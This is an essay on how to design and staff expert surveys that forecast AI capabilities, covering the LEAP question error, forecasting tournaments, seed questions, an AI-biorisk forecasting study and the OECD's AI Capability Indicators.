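The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose an expert thinks that rapid progress has a 23% chance. She also thinks that the panel's most common choice will be "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid, and with 20% probability if it isn't. For her, the chance that "rapid" comes out on top is

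0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

Her forecast of the share of votes is different again. In an example adapted from titotal's, she expects 86% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it is true and 20% otherwise. Her average expectation is then 35%, which is her best answer if the institute penalises the square of her error, as it did. If it penalised the size of the error instead, her best answer would be 20%, the share she thinks most likely.

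The same arithmetic in reverse gives the belief behind a published answer. If A is the answer, R the share of votes she expects if progress is rapid and N the share she expects if it is not, her probability of rapid progress is

p = (A − N) / (R − N)

If R is 86% and N is 20%, an answer of 23% means she gives rapid progress about a 5% chance. If R is 60% and N is 5%, the same answer means she gives it about a 33% chance.

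The institute's method works when the panel is sure to be unanimous and right. Bouchard used a volcano as a counterexample. If you ask what share of volcanologists in 2050 will say that Eyjafjallajökull has erupted since the survey, someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%. Under squared error, though, the best answer is 51%, which is the probability the organiser wanted. The scenarios are a problem for the method because panelists will probably disagree about which one came true.

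Few respondents probably did this arithmetic anyway. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not repeat at the end what respondents had to predict. titotal reports that at least one of them, a superforecaster (a generalist with a record of unusually accurate forecasts), later said he had misread the question. The institute's own report described the question differently in the text and in a footnote, and neither description matched what respondents had been asked.

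The institute had a good reason to ask about votes. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the votes and score the forecasts against them. Ezra Karger, who works there, added that the question separates a stubborn expert's own opinion from how he expects his peers to vote. titotal replied that a single number cannot do that. An answer of 50% could come from someone who trusts the panel and thinks rapid progress has an even chance, or from someone who thinks panelists vote at random.

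titotal would ask for the probability of rapid progress directly, then for the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and then for the share of panelists who would agree if progress really were rapid. This seems right to me­thodologically minded organisers only if respondents have time for it, but two extra questions are a small price for knowing what the experts believe.

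By early December 2025 the institute had corrected its report and announcement, which now state that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". It also agreed to make clear that a scenario is only the best match of the three. Karger maintained that the error didn't greatly affect the report's five main findings, and it did concern only one of 18 questions. But the correction can't establish what respondents thought they were being asked. In a separate survey that began in October 2025, before the criticism, the institute's researchers and their colleagues had already switched to asking for the probability that each scenario would be the most common choice.

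Bouchard originally complained about the slow scenario, in which AI can handle about half of all eight-hour freelance programming jobs and household robots can unload a dishwasher. Bouchard considered this close to human-level AI and feared that calling it "slow" would push answers upwards. One of the report's authors replied that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Respondents who disagree that much about the present can give the same forecast for 2030 while expecting very different amounts of progress, so each scenario also needs a question about what AI can do today.

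### A junior programmer's work

"Can AI do a junior programmer's work?" leaves all eight conditions unspecified. "Work" is also ambiguous, since it can mean the tasks or the whole job. Bouchard cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median date for human-level AI differed by 69 years between two versions of the question, essentially because one used "occupations" and the other "tasks". It is better to ask about tasks here because they can be tested.

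Suppose the survey opens on 1 March 2027. The organiser could ask:

> What is the probability that at least one AI system on general sale on 1 March 2027 would complete as many of the 100 tasks below as the junior programmers who first worked on them?

The conditions would be:

- **Systems:** any system that a company can buy on that date without special approval.
- **Tasks:** a random 100 of those that five named companies gave to programmers with less than two years' experience in the previous three months, including any they failed to finish. The code must be unpublished.
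- **Tools:** the AI developer's own agent software on its default settings, with the same code, documents and internet access that the programmer had. Nobody may adapt it to these tasks or help it.
- **Spending:** for each task, no more than the programmer's pay for the hours the task took.
- **Attempts:** one per task.
- **Success:** two senior programmers who don't know who wrote the code would accept it unchanged, with a third to break ties. They judge the junior programmers' code in the same way. Tampering with the tests counts as a failure.
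- **Source:** a named testing organisation runs the systems and publishes the results by 1 May 2027. If it doesn't, the organiser cancels the question.

Including the unfinished tasks avoids the flaw in ARC Prize's human baseline, which counts only successful players. The required success rate is whatever the junior programmers achieve, so nobody has to guess what "reliable" means. Luck still affects the score with 100 tasks, since a system that succeeds 80% of the time in the long run would usually score between 72 and 88. An expert who thinks the two sides are evenly matched should therefore give a probability well away from 0% and 100%. Moving the date for both the systems and the results a year ahead turns the question into a forecast.

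A yes would not mean that a company could do without junior programmers, because they also find out what unclear requests mean and eventually become senior programmers. A company that wants to know whether it could do without them needs a separate question. Because the conditions fill most of a page, the organiser should print the question again directly above the answer space, so that experts don't have to remember it as LEAP's respondents had to.

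## Choosing whom to ask

The question about junior programmers' tasks is precise enough to answer, but it isn't obvious who should answer it. A senior programmer who supervises juniors is a domain expert. She knows what the tasks involve and whether a company would accept the code, but may not know which AI systems came out last month. An AI specialist is more likely to know about new systems, but less likely to know what juniors at an insurance company do. A superforecaster may know neither at the start, but has practice in looking up how often similar things have happened and turning that into a probability.

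Domain experts, AI specialists and superforecasters also fall behind for different reasons. Domain experts read their own field's journals, and in medicine the average study appeared a year and a half after the AI models it covered. AI specialists can be up to date in their own subfield but well behind in a neighbouring one. Superforecasters can see a new result and discount it. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought that anyone who learned about AI from headlines would see 75 years of exaggerated claims and reasonably expect the latest ones to be exaggerated too.

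### The tournament of 2022

McCluskey was writing about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and the rest experts, made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. They could win prizes for accuracy and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares those answers with the forecasts.

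The institute calls anyone who answered questions in their own field a domain expert. On the AI questions, that means people with expertise in AI, so the table lists them as AI experts. The table shows the probability each group gave to the result that AI later reached.

| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
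| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each result two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did, but always less than 50%. Both groups underestimated AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most accurate group of participants beat the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be chance.

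The experts' more accurate forecasts about AI may owe as much to optimism as to knowledge. Experts on climate technology were also more optimistic than the superforecasters, and this made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. People who specialise in a technology may expect more from it, which makes their forecasts more accurate when the technology does well.

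Four AI results are also too few to settle who forecasts AI better, especially since they are so closely related. Suppose each group were a single forecaster with the probabilities in the table. If the results were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 500 on the experts' figures and 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters', which would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But better language models raised the scores on all four, so anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong on all of them. If the results count as one event, the odds favour the experts by only about 3 to 1.

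It is also unclear how much these experts knew about building AI. McCluskey didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. He thought the organisers had picked experts for having a respectable publication on one of the risks. Only five of the people who answered the question of when human-level AI would arrive were AI experts. The tournament is therefore little evidence of how the engineers who train language models would have done.

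*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion between the two sides, with incentives to share the best arguments, did not materially change either side's views on threats to humanity. McCluskey recalls that many superforecasters thought the recent progress in AI was hype and that he could not get them to look closely. An organiser shouldn't assume that knowledge will spread from the panel members who have it to the rest.

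The number of people on the panel mattered more than their type. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over a typical individual, more than five times the largest gap between groups. The medians were still no more accurate than extending the current trend, and individuals were no more accurate than assuming nothing would change. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities. On the AI benchmarks, however, assuming no change would have been badly wrong.

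### Superforecasters are not always behind

Superforecasters also did badly in another contest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes how Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters at the forecasting company Hypermind underestimated progress by the widest margin. Steinhardt himself and the users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated, meaning their probabilities most closely matched what happened. By the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low. The two contests covered the same years and shared at least one benchmark, MATH, so this result supports the tournament's less than it seems to.

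By 2026 the order had reversed on at least one question. In a survey that opened on 20 April, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours or more. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median superforecaster expected this by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2037. The superforecasters may have learned from their earlier misses, or they may just have been bolder on this question.

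The experts and superforecasters made nearly the same forecast for the end of 2026. The experts expected the longest 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours and the superforecasters expected 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Both forecasts imply a doubling time of about seven months, longer than the roughly four months METR had measured for models released since 2023. If the experts knew more about AI, it did not lead them to expect faster progress that year than the superforecasters did.

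The two groups also gave similar forecasts on a question about jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the experts' median forecast was that 7.8% of new hires at large technology companies in 2040 will have at most a year of experience. The superforecasters' median was 10%, and the figure today is 7%.

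### Forecasts from volunteers

Both groups' forecasts were far too low in 2022, but a different group came close on several AI benchmarks three years later. The website AI Digest invited anyone interested to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 people did. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, most came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

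In the table, o3 is a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

| | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
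| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers and technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The respondents were almost exactly right about RE-Bench and FrontierMath, though the RE-Bench result comes from one model on five of the seven problems, and other models might have scored higher. They were 20 points too low on Cybench. Epoch AI suspects, from the reasons some of them gave, that they neglected the existing trend and expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores. They were seven points too high on SWE-bench Verified.

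They did worse on questions outside the benchmarks. Revenue was nearly double what they forecast, and public concern was less than a third of what they forecast. Many were also too sure about revenue. Respondents could add a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the right answer. Only 58% of the ranges for revenue contained it, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified.

An out-of-date starting figure explains part of the revenue error. The survey's figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by the end of that year the three companies' combined revenue was about $6.4 billion, or 1.36 times as much. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow to 3.4 times the survey's figure. It actually grew to 4.75 times the correct one, a multiple 1.4 times as large. Together, these two errors made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.9, and they contributed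 about equally. Epoch AI attributes more of the error to growth, because many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

They also misjudged a risk that depends on biology as much as on AI. OpenAI rates the risk that its models could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high, and it did. Many had doubted that models could meaningfully help non-experts, and biology experts and superforecasters made the same mistake in a separate study.

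Some respondents answered before OpenAI announced o3, and others answered afterwards. o3 raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast from before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median from afterwards was around 10% too high, perhaps because the 25% was OpenAI's own measurement. Epoch AI's best result for o3 was 18.7%.

Nobody assigned people to answer early or late, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, what respondents knew on the day they answered seems to have made a large difference among fairly similar people. It also affects how well each person appears to have done. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's researchers, came 41st of 413 overall but eighth among the 138 who answered before o3.

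Views about the distant future mattered much less. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well on the benchmarks as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was likewise almost uncorrelated with beliefs about existential risk. These short-term records therefore don't justify giving either optimists or pessimists about the long run extra places on a panel.

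These results don't show that AI Digest's volunteers are better forecasters than the tournament's experts. The volunteers forecast one year ahead, while the tournament's participants had to forecast the Olympiad result nearly three years ahead, and a mistake about the rate of progress causes a much larger error over three years than over one. The volunteers also answered after two years of public experience with ChatGPT, which had shown how quickly language models could improve.

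Self-selection also limits the comparison. People who read a newsletter on AI progress and forecast benchmarks for fun probably have a short knowledge lag, which may be why they did well. The survey can't show how AI professionals in general would have done, let alone doctors or economists. AI Digest has since collected forecasts for 2026 in a survey that closed on 25 January 2026, but nobody can score them in full until the year is over.

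### Recruiting experts

An organiser who needs particular specialists can't wait for volunteers. In 2022 the OECD tested whether it could recruit many more computer scientists than its usual 10 to 15 to rate AI on science questions from PISA. According to Baret and colleagues, it listed about 170 experts in 19 countries. Its existing panel had recommended 119 of them, and OECD staff found the other 51 through laboratory websites, conference lists and similar sources.

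Only 44 of the 170 answered the first email. The OECD divided them at random into four groups of 11 and offered one group EUR 800, another co-authorship of a future report, a third both, and the last nothing. Eighteen experts completed the survey. The OECD also offered EUR 250 each to 19 graduate students, and 15 of them completed it. Students therefore made up nearly half of the 33 respondents.

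Offering a fee raised the completion rate. At least 13 of the 22 experts who were offered one completed the survey, compared with at most five of the 22 who were not. More than half of those offered only the fee finished, and the rate was higher still among those offered both the fee and co-authorship. Fewer than one in five of those offered only co-authorship finished. The experts said their main motive was interest in the assessment, but an organiser would be unwise to budget on that basis.

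The OECD's tests found no significant difference in response between experts who had been personally recommended and those who had not. About 11% of the recommended experts eventually completed the survey, compared with 10% of the others. Baret and colleagues also stress the value of recommendations because 77% of the experts who replied had one, but 70% of all the experts the OECD approached had one too. Recommendations save time in finding names, but they may also fill a panel with people who read the same papers as those who recommended them, so it is worth finding some members another way.

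The trial suggests that a small panel is usually enough for an average. Baret and colleagues report that a smaller group gives similar overall results to a larger one, and they doubt that large surveys of this kind are feasible on a regular basis. Averages are only part of the purpose, however, since a panel also has to include somebody who knows the latest result. If one suitable expert in ten knows it, a panel of n people chosen at random includes at least one of them with probability

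1 − 0.9^n

If one in ten experts has up-to-date knowledge, the chance that a randomly chosen panel includes at least one of them is 69% for 11 people, 79% for 15 and 96% for 30. Inviting one person who tests the relevant systems for a living is much easier than doubling the panel.

### A recommended mix

For a question like the one about junior programmers, a reasonable panel would have six AI specialists, five domain experts and four superforecasters. Neither the tournament nor the OECD tested such a mix, so the exact numbers are a matter of judgement. With fifteen people, the median can smooth out individual errors and everyone can still speak at a meeting.

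The AI specialists get the most places because they are the most likely to know what current systems can do. At least two should test or build coding agents, and the others should come from different subfields. Some can be graduate students, who cost the OECD less than a third as much and were far more willing to finish. AI Digest's respondents were mostly early in their careers and did well on benchmarks, although nobody has compared them directly with senior researchers. One or two members could work at AI companies. They may know about unreleased systems, but they may also want a higher fee, and the OECD found that people in industry often felt uncomfortable taking part because of business secrecy.

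Surveys include domain experts because a benchmark score does not show whether an AI system's work is good enough to use. These experts know which parts of the job the task list leaves out and which mistakes would be expensive. The organiser should prefer people who have recently used a current AI system in their own work, since others may be judging AI by a chatbot they tried two years ago. A survey that also asks about revenue or public opinion needs people who study those subjects, because AI Digest's respondents knew the benchmarks well and still got both wrong.

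The superforecasters should answer only the forecasting questions, and only after seeing how the rest of the panel rates AI's current abilities. Their record is in predicting events, and in 2022 too many of them dismissed recent progress as hype. They are still worth including because they did as well as the experts over all 38 questions and were less overoptimistic about climate technology. They also have less professional stake in whether AI succeeds.

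Members of the public don't belong on this kind of panel unless the organiser wants to know what the public thinks. In the tournament, a sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the difference between the 50th and third percentiles.

The report should give each group's answers separately as well as combined, so that readers can see whether answers differ by profession. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) does this for five groups: economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. Without recruiting anyone else, an organiser can also compare the answers with a simple continuation of the trend, which the tournament's participants failed to beat, and with an AI system's forecasts. The AI forecasts are worth including, since the Forecasting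 Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best systems level with superforecasters on a standard set of forecasting questions.

At the OECD's response rates, an organiser who pays everyone can expect about one completed survey for every six or seven experts approached. To fill the 11 places for AI specialists and domain experts, the organiser would have to contact about 72 people and pay EUR 8,800 in fees, if each of the 11 received the full EUR 800. Staff time is extra, and the OECD found that even a small panel took much more of it than expected.

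## Checking a panel's knowledge against test results

Even a carefully chosen panel will include people whose knowledge of AI is out of date. Asking panellists questions whose answers the organiser can check works better than asking how well informed they are, because nobody can list the results they haven't heard of. Specialists in expert elicitation use the term "seed question" for a question whose answer the organiser knows, or will soon learn, and the expert does not know.

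Seed questions are best known from the Classical Model, which Cooke published in 1991. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the usual format. For each seed, the expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, so that in her judgement the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below them. If her uncertainty is realistic, the true value will fall between the low and high numbers nine times in ten. Cooke uses the results to decide how much influence each expert gets. An organiser asking about AI can also use seeds to find out how old each expert's information is.

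### Dating an answer

Benchmark records are suitable for checking how current an expert's knowledge is because they change often and each has a date. The organiser asks the expert for the best score any AI system has achieved on a test, then looks up when that answer was last true.

Suppose the survey on junior programmers' tasks opens on 1 March 2027, and one of the senior programmers on the panel answers three seeds. All the scores are invented.

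| Test | Records, with the date of each | Her answer | Last true | Time since then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 50% (1 March 2026), 62% (1 August), 75% (1 December) | 62% | 30 November 2026 | 3 months |
| Adding features | 20% (1 April 2026), 34% (1 October), 45% (1 February 2027) | 20% | 30 September 2026 | 5 months |
| Reviewing code | 55% (1 January 2026), 66% (1 June), 80% (1 November) | 66% | 31 October 2026 | 4 months |

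The last column gives the shortest lag that fits each answer. The true lag may be longer. For example, 62% was the correct answer for bugs from 1 August to 30 November, so her information could date from any day in that period. All three answers were correct at once only from 1 August to 30 September 2026, so her knowledge of AI coding is between five and seven months old. If time horizons double every four months, her estimate of them is probably too low by a factor of between 2.4 and 3.4.

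Other experts' answers won't all match a single date. An AI specialist who answers 75%, 45% and 66% knows the latest records for bugs and features but is at least four months behind on code review. Averaging his lags would hide where he needs help. Another expert might say 90% for bugs, which no system has ever scored. That answer can't be dated, so the organiser should count it separately as an overestimate. Recording it as a lag of zero would rank an expert who overestimates AI among the best informed. An answer of 70% is probably a rough memory of the nearest record, 75%, and the organiser can give it that record's dates.

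Yes-or-no questions work the same way. If the question is whether any AI system has ever done something, "no" was last true the day before a system first did it. These questions are fairer to domain experts, because some of them use current AI every day but couldn't name a benchmark. For score questions, it helps to show them a sample task and ask how many out of 100 similar tasks the best system can do.

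### Choosing the seeds

A record that has stood for nine months makes a poor seed, since a correct answer shows only that the expert has heard of something nine months old. A test whose last three records were 97%, 98% and 99% is a poor source of seeds too, because people are unlikely to remember scores that precisely. The organiser also has to keep experts from looking up the answers. The OECD's experts had two weeks to do their ratings at home, and seeds in a survey like that would measure who searched for the answers. It is safer to ask the seed questions on a call, before any briefing, and to explain that the purpose is to find out what the panel needs to read.

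*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) reports that Cooke's critic Clemen has suggested the Classical Model probably needs more than 10 seeds, but warns that every extra seed takes up more of the experts' time. With a dozen seeds in Cooke's three-number format, an organiser can distinguish old information from overconfidence. If an expert's information is old, the true scores will be above her middle number nearly every time, whereas if she is overconfident, they will fall outside her range on both sides. If the seeds were independent, a well-calibrated expert would have 11 or more of 12 true scores above her middle numbers only 0.3% of the time.

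AI benchmarks are far from independent, though. One new model can set records on many tests in a day, and an expert who missed it will get all of those seeds wrong. Calleo studied the same problem in three social-science surveys, where the seeds included the same indicator for several regions or years, and estimated that 18 to 21 seeds carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. There is also a limit to what more seeds can add:

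effective number of seeds < 3.684 / ρ

where ρ is the lowest correlation between the experts' surprises on any two seeds. If ρ is 0.25, no number of seeds is worth more than about 15 independent ones, and if it is 0.5, the limit is about 7. These figures apply to Cooke's calibration score, and nobody seems to have worked out the equivalent for dating answers. But the remedy is the same, which is to choose records that different companies set in different months.

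Some seeds should also be disappointing results, because otherwise an expert who always gives high estimates will look up to date. One candidate is a trial in which novices with access to language models did no better at laboratory tasks than novices without it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that most forecasters failed to predict this result.

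### The study of AI and biological risk

In 2025 a panel badly misjudged a question of this kind, although nobody had planned it as a seed question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters. The respondents estimated the chance that human activity would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then estimated it again for 13 hypothetical cases in which a language model had reached a certain capability by early 2026.

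The experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.3% a year, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some of the other capabilities raised the median by about as much. The superforecasters gave similar answers. Most respondents expected AI to match the top team only after 2030.

The test measures whether someone can work out what went wrong in a laboratory experiment with viruses. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, developed it with the Center for AI Safety. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The developer of a newer language model gives its own results in that report.

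TIME reports that the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The respondents didn't know that Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a co-author of the study, was testing AI systems for this capability. According to the abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the institute and SecureBio compared AI systems with teams of virologists because the experts had attached so much risk to the capability. They found that OpenAI's o3 had matched the top team by April 2025, at least five and a half years before most respondents expected it.

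The comparison needed teams because team members can correct each other's mistakes and fill gaps in each other's knowledge, so a result against individuals wouldn't have settled the question. SecureBio had a result against individuals, in which virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8% on the test. The institute set the bar at the best of five teams, which is higher still than the average team. But with only five teams, a sixth might have done better than any of them. The institute also uses "match" in the text but "outperform" in a chart caption, so it is unclear whether a tie with the best team would be enough.

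### What the panel got wrong

The institute concludes that experts are underestimating what language models can do now, but there are at least two other explanations. The respondents answered before SecureBio published its results, so they hadn't overlooked a published score. They may also have understood the models of early 2025 fairly well but expected slow progress. To tell these explanations apart, the institute would have needed to ask how the best model of the day compared with an average virologist, as well as when AI would match the best team.

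The respondents may also have overestimated the virologists. The teams took the test after the survey, so respondents had to forecast when AI would match a score nobody yet knew. Someone who imagined a top team getting 90% of the questions right could have known exactly what AI could do and still have said 2035. Individual virologists averaged 22.1%, which suggests that overestimating them could have affected the forecasts a great deal. An organiser who asks when AI will match people should therefore also ask respondents to estimate the AI's score and the people's.

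How the institute recruited its panel is also a concern, but it probably doesn't explain this mistake. The blog post *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* points out that only 46 of about 1,500 invited experts, or 3%, finished. The institute had told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work. People willing to spend that long on AI and epidemics may be unusually worried about them, which could make the 0.3% and 1.5% estimates too high. But they probably also know more about AI than the colleagues who declined, so the full 1,500 might well have put the date even later.

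### From 0.3% to 1.5%

TIME reported the finding under a headline saying that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. The headline takes the experts at their word: they said the risk would be 1.5% if AI could match the top team, and it can. Their two estimates are consistent with this if they thought an early match unlikely. For a single expert who gave the median answers,

0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

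where q is the chance she gave to AI matching the team by early 2026, and r is the risk if it didn't. If q was 5%, r comes to about 0.24%. About three quarters of her 0.3% then comes from the case in which AI has not yet matched the team. Once she learns that it has, 0.3% no longer expresses her view. (Medians of a whole group needn't obey this equation exactly, so it only illustrates the reasoning.) The equation also provides a check on the answers, because q can't be more than 20% without making r negative. An expert who gives 0.3% and 1.5% and also thinks an early match has an even chance has contradicted herself.

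It would still be a mistake to enter 1.5% in a risk register as a measured value. When the experts imagined a model that could match the top team, they may have assumed it would also be good at other things, such as guiding a beginner through practical work. If later evidence shows that it isn't, their estimate was for a slightly different case. The estimate also depends on safeguards. In a separate case, in which AI let half of non-experts make influenza virus, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies prevented users from getting round their models' safeguards and the law required companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

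A survey of a different panel also gives reason to doubt that experts would move to 1.5%. Parry and colleagues ran it after August 2025, when SecureBio's results were already public, and the median estimate for a similar event in 2028 was again 0.3%. These respondents may not have known about the top team, or may not have thought it important. The best evidence would come from asking the original experts again, which the institute told TIME it planned to do.

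Waiting to see whether an epidemic occurs would do little to establish the annual risk. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is 14%, and if it is 0.3%, the chance is 3%, so ten years without one are likely either way. The panel was wrong about when AI would match a team of virologists, which is one of the few parts of its reasoning that anyone can check without a long wait.

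### The objection that a test is not a laboratory

Answering questions about failed experiments is different from doing experiments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* itself says that the test measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability." Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that benchmarks nearly always leave out real-world complexities, including the physical obstacles that make some people sceptical of AI biorisk altogether. The laboratory trial with novices supports this objection, as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports "a gap between in silico benchmarks and real-world utility."

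None of this excuses the panel's forecast. The institute asked when AI would match the top team on this particular test, which even a virologist who thinks the test is worthless could have predicted. The test result settles that question, whether or not the test is a good guide to what happens in a laboratory.

The objection is much stronger against the step from 0.3% to 1.5%, but there it challenges the experts' judgement. They knew the test was written, and the median expert still associated passing it with five times the risk. Anyone who believes practical skill is the real obstacle should argue that the median expert gave the test too much weight. Running the test again wouldn't resolve that disagreement, but a laboratory trial might.

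This also shows how to divide the work between experts and testers. The experts were useful for saying which result would matter and how much, but they were poor judges of whether it was about to happen, which a direct test settled within months. An organiser could first ask the panel which results would change its estimates most, then check whether any AI system has already achieved them.

### Measuring instead of asking

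The OECD came to a similar division after years of asking computer scientists to rate AI on tests designed for people. The second volume of its project on AI and skills describes three approaches. The OECD first had experts rate AI on education tests, and then on the practical tests that certify people for occupations. Finally, it commissioned other experts to work out how to select good direct tests of AI and combine them into indicators.

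The disagreement over numeracy was one reason to look beyond ratings. Another was that a test designed for people may reveal little about a machine. Job Market Monitor's *AI and the Future of Skills* (2024) explains that the designers of such tests assume everyone who takes them shares the same basic abilities. A person who can read a question and recognise the objects in a photograph can normally do both together, so the designers needn't check. This wasn't a safe assumption for most AI systems of the time. A good score on a reading test therefore didn't show that a system had the broader skill the test measures in people.

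Benchmark results come from running real systems, so experts don't have to guess how an imaginary one would do. The OECD still needed experts because the benchmarks were scattered, but mainly to decide which tests to trust and how to interpret the results.

### The OECD's indicators

The result was the AI Capability Indicators, which the OECD released in June 2025. Their nine scales cover language, vision, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, learning and memory, critical thinking (including about one's own thinking), handling objects, and robot intelligence. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving web pages, and level 5 would require matching every aspect of the human ability. AI's rating on each scale is the highest level at which it performs robustly and reliably.

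According to the OECD, a core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists helped build the scales, and 25 researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The ratings use whatever evidence exists, including formal tests, competitions and studies of individual systems, and experts judge whether it is relevant and fill the gaps. The middle levels often have standard benchmarks, but at the higher levels the experts sometimes had to estimate without solid measurements. One rating can therefore rest on years of test results while another on the same chart rests largely on opinion.

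The scales describe the state of the art as a whole, which also settles the old argument over whether experts should rate one system or several. The OECD warns that any particular system may lack some of the abilities its level implies, so an employer can't tell from the ratings whether a single product can do everything a job requires.

The OECD finalised the ratings in November 2024, before o3 was even announced, and released them seven months later. By November 2026 they were two years old. Over two years, time horizons on software tasks would grow 64-fold if they doubled every four months, and 13-fold at METR's slower long-run rate. The five levels are broad, so a rating goes out of date more slowly than a score does. But a reader can't tell from a rating of 3 whether AI had barely reached that level or was close to the next one.

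The OECD calls this a beta version and planned the first regular update for the beginning of 2026. It also planned to survey experts monthly from 2026 about capabilities that public benchmarks don't cover. CADE's *OECD releases framework to evaluate AI capabilities against human skills* notes that the OECD doesn't want anyone to treat the ratings as definitive.

### From indicators to jobs

In May 2026 the OECD used the indicators to measure occupations' exposure to AI. It compared AI's level on each of the nine scales with the level an occupation requires, and combined the differences into an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means AI is close to the level the job requires. OECD (2026) found the smallest gaps in routine information processing and administrative work, and the largest in jobs that require contextual judgement, understanding of other people, complex decisions and responsibility.

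Old ratings can distort such an index. Suppose a simplified version adds up the levels AI is missing for each job. If a bookkeeper's job requires level 3 in language and level 4 in problem solving, and AI was rated at 3 and 2, the gap is two levels. If AI has since risen to level 3 in problem solving, the true gap is one, but the published figure stays at two until somebody rates AI again. As long as AI keeps improving, this error would always make the index understate exposure. The error would be largest for occupations that depend on AI's fastest-improving abilities, so the ranking of jobs could change as well.

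Press coverage made the measure sound more current than it may be. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) described the risk of displacement as immediate for much of the clerical workforce. If the measure uses the ratings released in 2025, its "current" AI was 18 months old at publication. The OECD makes a more modest claim, offering the measure as a guide to the next 5 to 10 years and saying that the actual effects will depend on adoption, regulation and choices by companies and societies.

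### Where judgement is still needed

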